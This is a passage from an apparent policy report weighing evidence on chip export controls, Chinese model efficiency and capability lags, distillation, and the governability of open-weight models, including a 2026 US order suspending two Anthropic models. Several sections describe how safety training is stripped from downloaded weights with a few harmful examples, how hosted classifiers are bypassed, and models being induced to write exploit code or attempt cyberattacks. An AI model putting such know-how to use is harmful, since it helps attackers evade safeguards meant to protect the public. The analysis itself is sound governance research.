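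The best evidence for the optimists on political will is that Washington has kept and tightened its controls on chipmaking tools since 2018, as the presidency passed from Republican to Democrat and back, and has persuaded two allies to join. On their own, the H20 and H200 decisions would be moderate evidence against the optimists. But they came from the same administration that retreated from the Diffusion Rule, and followed lobbying by the same company, so they add less evidence than a separate event would.

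Multiplied together, the ratios favour the optimistic verdict on capacity by about 1.3 and the pessimistic verdict on will by about 1.1. Both are close to 1, which would be no evidence either way. They hardly separate the optimists from those who think control is time-limited, since both groups expected the chokepoints to hold in 2026. Although the result on capacity is nearly even overall, controls on tools and memory, which only a few companies can supply, have held up far better than controls on finished chips, which many companies can resell.

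## Do efficient Chinese models cancel the chip advantage?

Keeping chips from China achieves little if Chinese developers can match American models using far fewer chips. Many people concluded that they could in January 2025, after DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1. The model came close to the best American reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer). The most widely reported cost was about $6 million, while outsiders estimated that rival models had cost tens of millions.

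### What the $6 million paid for

The $5.576 million figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers the final training of V3, the general model on which DeepSeek built R1. That training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that the US government let China buy until October 2023. DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that the result excludes earlier research and the trial runs behind the design. The figure also excludes staff costs and the cost of buying the chips.

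SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus another $944 million to run. It also estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer, an investment firm that also used them for trading. The $6 million V3 run was a small part of DeepSeek's budget, and a newcomer with only that much money could not have produced the model.

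DeepSeek then trained V3 further in reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version, for which the model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked which were right, and training made the better-than-average answers more likely. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The reasoning training cost $294,000 on top of the $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

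DeepSeek says it trained R1 on 512 H800s, after preparatory experiments on older A100s. American officials say it also obtained large volumes of banned H100s, while Nvidia says DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s, according to a Reuters story published by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. If the officials are right, R1 is weaker evidence of what a company can do without restricted chips.

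DeepSeek did save compute in the final run. V3 uses 37 billion of its adjustable values at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion word fragments, so the 6 × N × D rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 took more than eleven times as many, yet V3 scored higher in DeepSeek's own tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

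DeepSeek's figures are also plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's size and got 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore seems to follow the scaling laws, and a developer that used the same methods with ten times the compute should still get a better model.

### How V3 saved compute

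In an ordinary model, every adjustable value helps to process every word fragment. V3 uses a "mixture of experts", which splits most layers into many small networks and sends each fragment through only a few of them. In each of these layers:

1. The fragment arrives as a list of numbers.
2. A router compares this list with one for each of 256 experts and gives every expert a score for how well it matches.
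3. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
4. Those eight process the fragment, and so does a ninth expert that handles every fragment.
5. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about one in eighteen to process each fragment of text. Using them all would have taken about eighteen times as many operations to train the model, but would probably also have made it better, so the saving for a model of equal quality is probably less than eighteenfold.

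The design has drawbacks. All 671 billion values have to stay in memory, and fragments have to travel between the chips that hold different experts. If the router keeps sending fragments to the same few experts, their chips are overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek dealt with this by slightly lowering the scores of busy experts after each training step and raising those of idle ones.

The H800's slowed connections made moving data between chips especially difficult. DeepSeek arranged the training so that chips could calculate with one batch of data while exchanging another, and it sent each fragment to no more than four servers. Managing these transfers took up 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip. DeepSeek complained of "significant inefficiencies" and asked chipmakers for better hardware, but skilled engineers could get around most of the difficulty.

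V3 also saved compute by using less precise numbers. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which developers usually store in 16 bits each. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, so a single very large number in a table can cause the small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek divided each table into small groups of numbers and scaled each group separately, so that an extreme number affected only its own group. It also added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of ordinary training.

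DeepSeek published these methods, so American companies can use them too. The methods close the gap only if they help Chinese companies more than American ones.

### From R1 to Kimi K3

Chinese developers have since used their savings to train larger models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion adjustable values and uses 49 billion at a time, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion word fragments, which implies about 10²⁵ operations, or three times as many as V3 took. V4 is also much cheaper to run on long texts. With a million fragments of text, it needs 27 percent as many operations per new fragment as its predecessor and 10 percent as much memory for earlier text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cut running costs further in September.

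In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an even larger model. It has 2.8 trillion adjustable values and uses 104 billion at a time, choosing 16 of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). If Moonshot trained it on as much text as V4, the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, six times as many as V3's. Moonshot charged $15 per million fragments of output, over four times V4's price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a cheap substitute for American models.

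American companies have become more efficient too. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above. This advantage is modest and does not suggest that V4's developer has found a way round the need for chips.

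### How far behind are Chinese models?

The capability lag is the time a follower takes to match a leading model's level of ability. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index, and every model that has led it since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

CAISI put V4 about eight months behind. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen so that the formula below fits the results as closely as possible:

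P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rates models on a scale where a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

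DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, based on reasoning tests. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the two estimates. V4 scored 97 percent on a public mathematics test where GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and V4 may also be weaker at long programming tasks. CAISI belongs to a government that would like to be ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate is probably the better one.

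Stanford University's 2.7 percent gap looks much smaller, but it is based on user ratings, which can hide a large gap on hard tasks because people often cannot tell a stronger model from a weaker one on everyday questions. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a user rating of 1,503, 2.7 percent above the best Chinese model. That percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same gap would be nearly 9 percent. The difference is about 40 points, and under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI notes that users also preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5 mini, about 56 percent of the time.

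Kimi K3 made the disagreement worse. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot, the model's developer, said K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

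The most detailed estimate of how far K3 trails the US frontier is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). K3 was less than two months behind on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives much of its weight to short programming tasks and office work. It was about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader index, and on one of the hardest mathematics tests it did worse than an American model released seven months earlier. Another blogger, thezvi, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the gap was six months.

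| Source | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, broad index | Best models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, public and private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, reasoning tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 3–6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |

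K3 was also significantly worse than the latest frontier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular tests at the expense of other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of Moonshot's competitors, but the government test results are consistent with his suspicion.

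The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese company releases a new model and grows until the next release, so a figure from launch week understates the typical lag. When scaling01 fitted trend lines instead, the lag on Epoch AI's index was about six months. All these estimates are based on public releases, so they miss models that American companies are using internally or have given only to selected customers.

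The broader measures therefore suggest that Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026, with no clear sign that the gap has grown since 2023. The figures don't cover models released after K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and American companies have also released stronger models since July.

A lag can matter more over time even if its length stays the same. According to scaling01, the length of programming tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months ahead can do tasks four times as long.

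### What a tenfold cut in compute buys

A simple formula shows how much delay to expect from a shortage of chips. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold every year and a rival always has 1/k as much. The leader had the rival's present amount T years ago, when its own was smaller by a factor of g^T. Setting g^T equal to k gives:

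T = ln k ÷ ln g

A reasonable starting value for k is 10, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and the slowest estimate of efficiency gains that Barnett cites is threefold a year, so g is about 12. The lag is then ln(10) ÷ ln(12) = 2.30 ÷ 2.48 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

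| Leader's compute compared with rival's (k) | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 14 months |

Cutting a rival's compute tenfold delays the rival by about 11 months, and cutting it a hundredfold only doubles the delay. Limiting compute can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier, but it can't permanently deny the rival any particular ability. Whether an 11-month delay is worth having depends on how governments use it. It could be long enough to patch important software, but it is too short to negotiate most treaties.

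The formula assumes that the rival adds chips as fast as the leader. If it could add none, its effective compute would grow only through efficiency, which triples it each year in this example. The lag would start at 11 months and grow by nearly seven months each year, and the rival would take about 25 months to reach the leader's present level. Chinese companies have kept adding chips by buying, smuggling and renting them, so a rule that stopped them from adding more would matter far more than a one-off cut.

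The observed lag of about seven months is shorter than the 11 months the formula gives. One possible reason is that effective compute grows faster than the example assumes. With k = 10, a seven-month lag requires g to be about 52. If hardware grows fourfold a year, efficiency would have to grow about thirteenfold. That is high, but the range Barnett cites goes up to sixtyfold.

Alternatively, the compute gap may be smaller than tenfold. With g = 12, a seven-month lag implies a 4.3-fold gap. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three. The real ratio is probably higher, because American chips are better on average and CSIS's Chinese total includes over three times as many A800s and H800s as ChinaTalk estimates. CSIS also argues that national totals matter less than whether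 China can gather enough chips for one leading company. It thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but would struggle by 2030, when a single run might need millions.

Compute does not determine ability as neatly as the formula implies, so having more chips does not guarantee a better model. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, used nearly ninety times as much training compute as R1, yet the two have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index. R1 benefited from its reasoning training, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 used its compute inefficiently.

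### Learning from a stronger model

Chinese developers might also have made up for having less compute by using their American rivals' work. Epoch AI considers whether a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs.

The paper gives reasons to doubt that trailing companies innovate faster than the leaders. DeepSeek has produced important ideas, and a chip shortage encourages companies to take risks on methods that save compute. But testing ideas also requires chips, and richer companies can run more experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

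AI companies copy each other quickly. Several released reasoning models within months of o1. But a follower still has to work out which methods matter and run its own training, while the leader keeps improving its models and can copy the follower too.

Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader. DeepSeek trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion adjustable values on R1's outputs, and the resulting model solved 72.6 percent of AIME problems, against 79.8 percent for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 percent, so the model being trained cannot be arbitrarily small. Distilling R1 took little data, about 4 billion word fragments, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

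Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower reach similar ability with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. In the example with g = 12, using only 2.3 times less compute is enough to shorten the lag from 11 months to seven. Distillation alone could therefore explain the difference, although there is little evidence of how much it reduces the compute needed.

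How much Chinese companies rely on distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns. The three American companies have an interest in making their rivals' success look copied. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation improves a model only so far and Chinese researchers had published real innovations. K3's weakness at cyberattacks is consistent with distillation playing a partial role, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one explanation for that weakness.

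A distilled model still depends on someone else's expensive training run. If Chinese companies needed the outputs of American models to stay close, chips would still determine who leads, but the lead would be hard to protect once customers could use the model. American companies could make distillation harder by detecting users who collect outputs in bulk, and they have begun to share information about them. They could also withhold their best models from the public.

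In April 2026, Anthropic partly restricted access to Mythos Preview's outputs by releasing the model only to selected companies. Based on the trends for Moonshot and Zhipu, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after Mythos's release. A much longer gap would suggest that restricting access to a model's outputs slows followers down. It would not prove this, because Mythos is also unusually large and the forecast is uncertain by several months.

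### A China without export controls

Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if the United States had never restricted chip sales, so their steady lag has more than one reasonable explanation.

Optimists can say that the controls stopped China from catching up. Chinese companies have many of the world's best AI researchers and would have bought far more chips if they could. China's leading developers say they are short of computing power, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has suggested that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening". Developers that want chips have a reason to complain of a shortage, but Tang also had a reason to tell customers and investors that Zhipu was keeping up, which makes the admission more informative than an ordinary complaint.

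Pessimists can argue that the lag would have been about the same without the controls. Chinese companies have less money as well as fewer chips. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Mistral, a French developer, faces no American ban on buying chips, but its May 2025 model scored lower on Epoch AI's index than R1, which was four months older. Controls may even have helped Chinese developers by forcing them to become efficient.

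People who see control as time-limited can accept parts of both arguments. Chan, whose view is close to theirs, thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but are unlikely to halt it, and may speed up China's chip industry in the long run.

The two sides would have to settle how much of the compute gap comes from the controls rather than from money. Alibaba's plan comes to less than $18 billion a year, so Microsoft was spending about 4.5 times as much. Suppose that money alone would have left Chinese developers with a 4.5-fold disadvantage in compute, and that the controls raised it to tenfold. Using the formula with g = 12, the controls would then have added about four months to the lag. If money alone would have left them with a tenfold disadvantage, the controls would have added nothing. This is a rough illustration, because Alibaba might have invested more if it could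 have bought better chips.

V3 and R1 are especially weak evidence about the effect of strict controls, because DeepSeek trained them on H800 chips, which Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell to China. A ban that covered the H800 from the start would have been a better test.

### Grading the evidence

The grades again compare the optimistic verdict with the pessimistic one.

| Event | Capacity | Will |
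|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.5) | None (1) |
| No clear growth in the lag by mid-2026 | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.7) | None (1) |

The probability of a Chinese model as good and as cheap as R1 was perhaps 0.4 if the optimists are right and 0.6 if the pessimists are. The two figures are close because optimists also expect any given level of ability to get cheaper, and they knew China had bought H800s. Those who see control as time-limited would have given R1 about the same probability as the pessimists, so R1 does not help us choose between those two verdicts.

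The steady lag is slightly better evidence. The optimists expected the controls to widen it, but only gradually, and Washington still let Chinese companies buy H20s until 2025 and rent better chips abroad. A probability of 0.45 seems fair for a steady lag if the optimists are right, and 0.75 if the pessimists are. These figures already take R1 into account, so their ratio can be multiplied by the ratio for R1. The result is about 2.5 in the pessimists' favor, which is still weak evidence. Distillation gets no separate grade because it is one possible cause of the steady lag. Neither R1 nor the lag is evidence about governments' will, because companies caused both and no government had to decide anything.

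A pessimist could say that 0.45 is too high, since nearly four years of controls should have had a visible effect. If the figure were 0.2, the ratio would rise to almost 4 and the evidence would be moderate. An optimist could reply that the lag would have shrunk without the controls, but nobody can check this.

The optimists would find it harder to explain a Chinese model that was trained entirely on Chinese chips and came within a few months of the frontier. If they had given this a 5% chance and the pessimists had given it 20%, such a model would by itself be moderate evidence for the pessimists' view.

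## Can released models be governed?

DeepSeek's R1 and V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and get most of what their developers achieved. A law that covers only hosted services can therefore keep a dangerous ability from the public only until an open-weight model has it.

### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, open-weight models were far behind closed ones. On SemiAnalysis's average of four tests, scaled so that the best result of the period counted as 100, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek's open-weight V3 was within two points of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

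The lags in the table below come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open-weight release, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index, and counted the days between the two release dates.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Adjustable values | Lag at release |
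|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta (US) | July 2023 | 70 billion | – |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 71 days |
| R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 671 billion | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | About 3 trillion | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 175 days |

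Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Epoch AI's index, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. American companies could publish stronger models than they do. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141, and two days later launched GPT-5, which scores 150, as a hosted service. Alibaba had published a model that scores 146 the month before.

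The number of developers has grown as well. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes ten designs from January and February 2026. One came from Arcee AI, an American start-up that Raschka had not been following, and is about as large as Llama 3.1. Belfield hoped regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. That may still work for frontier models, but many more companies can now build models that would have been at the frontier two years ago.

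By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), and users were increasingly adding altered versions of existing ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls their adoption "brutally concentrated" in a few of them, so most matter little to a regulator. Governments could therefore focus on a few publishers, but each government has authority over only some of them.

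### Why safeguards do not survive a release

Anthropic trains its hosted models to refuse dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers also check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

Only the refusals are part of the weights. The classifiers and the monitoring run on the company's own computers, so someone who has downloaded a model can run it without them. More training can remove the refusals. Gomes cites research in which ten harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, and a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that this takes minutes. Closed models have the same weakness if their owners let customers retrain them, but an owner can inspect the training material or withdraw the service.

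An attacker may not even need to remove Kimi K3's safeguards. An American and British test published by NIST, the American standards agency, found that they did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks.

A developer also cannot recall or fix the copies that other people hold. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published K3 under a restrictive licence. However, a licence mainly restrains businesses worth suing.

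The best open-weight models are so large that governments still have one useful way to control their use, which is to require companies that rent out chips to check their customers. Even at half a byte per value, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than sixteen H100s can hold in memory. Eighteen could hold it, and renting them at $2 an hour per chip would cost $36 an hour. A criminal group can afford that, but it has to find a company that will rent it the chips. This doesn't work for smaller models, because people can run compressed versions on their own computers.

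### A lead of a few months

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months.

The gap looks smaller on some measures. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka used another Artificial Analysis index, built for comparisons over time, on which K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December.

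Open-weight models appear to lag further behind on private tests, which developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and finds open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 showed a similar difference. In both cases, the private tests are probably the better measure of the lag.

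For a government worried about cyberattacks, the most relevant figure is AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. In 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks. The open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, according to the result Clark quotes. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open-weight models did somewhat worse on the longer attacks. In the test that NIST published, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

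Suppose a law required companies that host AI models to block requests for help with a certain kind of attack. If closed models were the first able to help, the law would delay attackers by roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models, perhaps four to eight months. After that, attackers could use an open-weight model. The law would still protect against whatever only the newest closed models could do, so it would be worth having if defenders used the delay, as Toner proposes. But legislators would have to pass it before closed models gained the ability. If they passed it afterwards and gave companies 90 days to comply, as BIS gave data centres in November 2026, most of a four-month lag would be over before the law applied.

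The lag matters less for simple frauds, for which a model from two years ago may be good enough.

### What attackers have done with open models

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software that was designed to test a company's defences and runs AI models as agents. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to hosted models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

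The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no novel weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no abilities they would otherwise lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which mostly hurts organisations that neglect basic security.

This is the best evidence so far that open-weight models contribute to real harm, but it does not show how much they contribute. The NCSC named open models and illegal resellers together, so some attackers were using closed models that were supposed to have safeguards. If every open-weight model had disappeared in September, more attackers would presumably have gone to the resellers. They would have paid more, and the companies hosting the models could have caught some of them.

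The NCSC's assessment also changed quickly. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Officials said they had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though developers were finding far more. Horne said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported the rise in attacks. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the agency published on 1 December, warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. If open-weight models stay several months behind the frontier, attackers in 2027 will have tools that only closed models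 offer now, and the NCSC's reassurance that nothing is novel may not last.

### What developers hold back

Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make the model safer. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stages of training. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

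Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which gives a model the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw and three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives comparison scores of 33.3 percent for K3 and 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash.

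The cut doubled the model's failures but left it more than twice as successful as K3. Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid extending what AI can do in cyberattacks through an open release, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cut also lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above V4.1-Flash's to below it, so attackers already had an open-weight model that did better on this test. If other developers followed the same rule, open models would always trail closed ones in hacking by at least three months. Cutting much further might be expensive for Moonshot, because the knowledge a model needs to repair software also helps it break software.

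Other developers control their best models by keeping the weights private. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, as available only through a hosted service, although Alibaba publishes many smaller models. The data list Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, the same way, so Meta, which published Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, no longer publishes every model it makes. These companies can charge for access to a model that nobody else has, so their choices are little evidence of concern about safety. But withholding the weights has the same effect as it would if done as a precaution, and it shows that open releases depend on business decisions that could change.

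The EU AI Act slightly favours openness. It excuses developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some duties, mainly keeping technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. K3 probably took about twice that, so the exemption would not cover it, while most models that run on a personal computer are far below the threshold. Gomes points out another gap, which concerns people who alter a model. They take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the European Commission's guidelines would not count removing a model's refusals, because it takes so little computing.

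### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 show how much more a government can do about a hosted model than about one whose weights are public. Anthropic had launched both on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for cyberdefence.

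At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

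Anthropic later said that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model it tested could produce the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models, so others could check its claim. If Anthropic was right, the order stopped both Americans and foreigners from using Fable 5 while a Chinese model that could write the same code stayed available.

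The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests about code. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its strongest models for testing. Fortune (2026) interpreted this promise as an attempt to avoid further delays. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

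In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order was also crude. Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence and that the same standard would halt almost every new model. Still, a single letter was enough to get a model with hundreds of millions of users taken offline, and within three weeks Anthropic had changed the safeguards on every copy. No government could take K3.1 Pro offline or get the safeguards changed on every copy of it.

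### The case for openness

Gomes thinks restricting open-weight models could make AI less safe. Few countries can train a frontier model. Only 39 have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. The rest can use a foreign company's hosted service or adapt a published model. If rich countries stopped publishing weights, Gomes expects users elsewhere to turn to unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or choose suppliers beyond the reach of Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI.

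Some of the evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. This shows how easily people get round a ban when a better tool is readily available, but not that anyone was harmed or that the same would happen with models that need eighteen expensive chips.

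The argument is strongest against a ban by one country. If the United States had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, attackers would have lost nothing, because Moonshot had published a stronger model four weeks earlier. Companies that wanted to run an American model on their own computers would have had to use a weaker one or a Chinese one. Gomes's prediction assumes that users can move to an equally good model elsewhere, which they could not simply do if the United States and China both enforced a ban.

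Openness also helps defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that abilities should spread gradually. A hospital can test its own systems with an open-weight model without triggering a classifier. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how fast the defenders act, and Microsoft's trouble patching SharePoint suggests that many will be slow.

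Gomes would keep models open and build controls into the chips, which would verify what they were running and limit unapproved work under the oversight of an international body. This is an attractive compromise, but chips already in use lack such features, and the methods are still too easy to evade, as Baker and colleagues warned. For now, developers must choose between publishing a model without these controls and not publishing it.

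### How much these events prove

Governments have hardly tried to control open-weight releases, so most of the evidence is about whether they are willing to. These ratios compare the optimistic verdict with the pessimistic one.

| Event | Capacity | Will |
|---|---|---|
| Open models stay within months of the frontier | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.2) | None (1) |
| Governments permit releases from Llama 3.1 to Ergo | None (1) | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.6) |
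| Attackers use open models | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.3) | None (1) |
| Moonshot trims K3.1 Pro | None (1) | None (1) |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weak, for the optimistic (1.2) | Weak, for the optimistic (1.5) |

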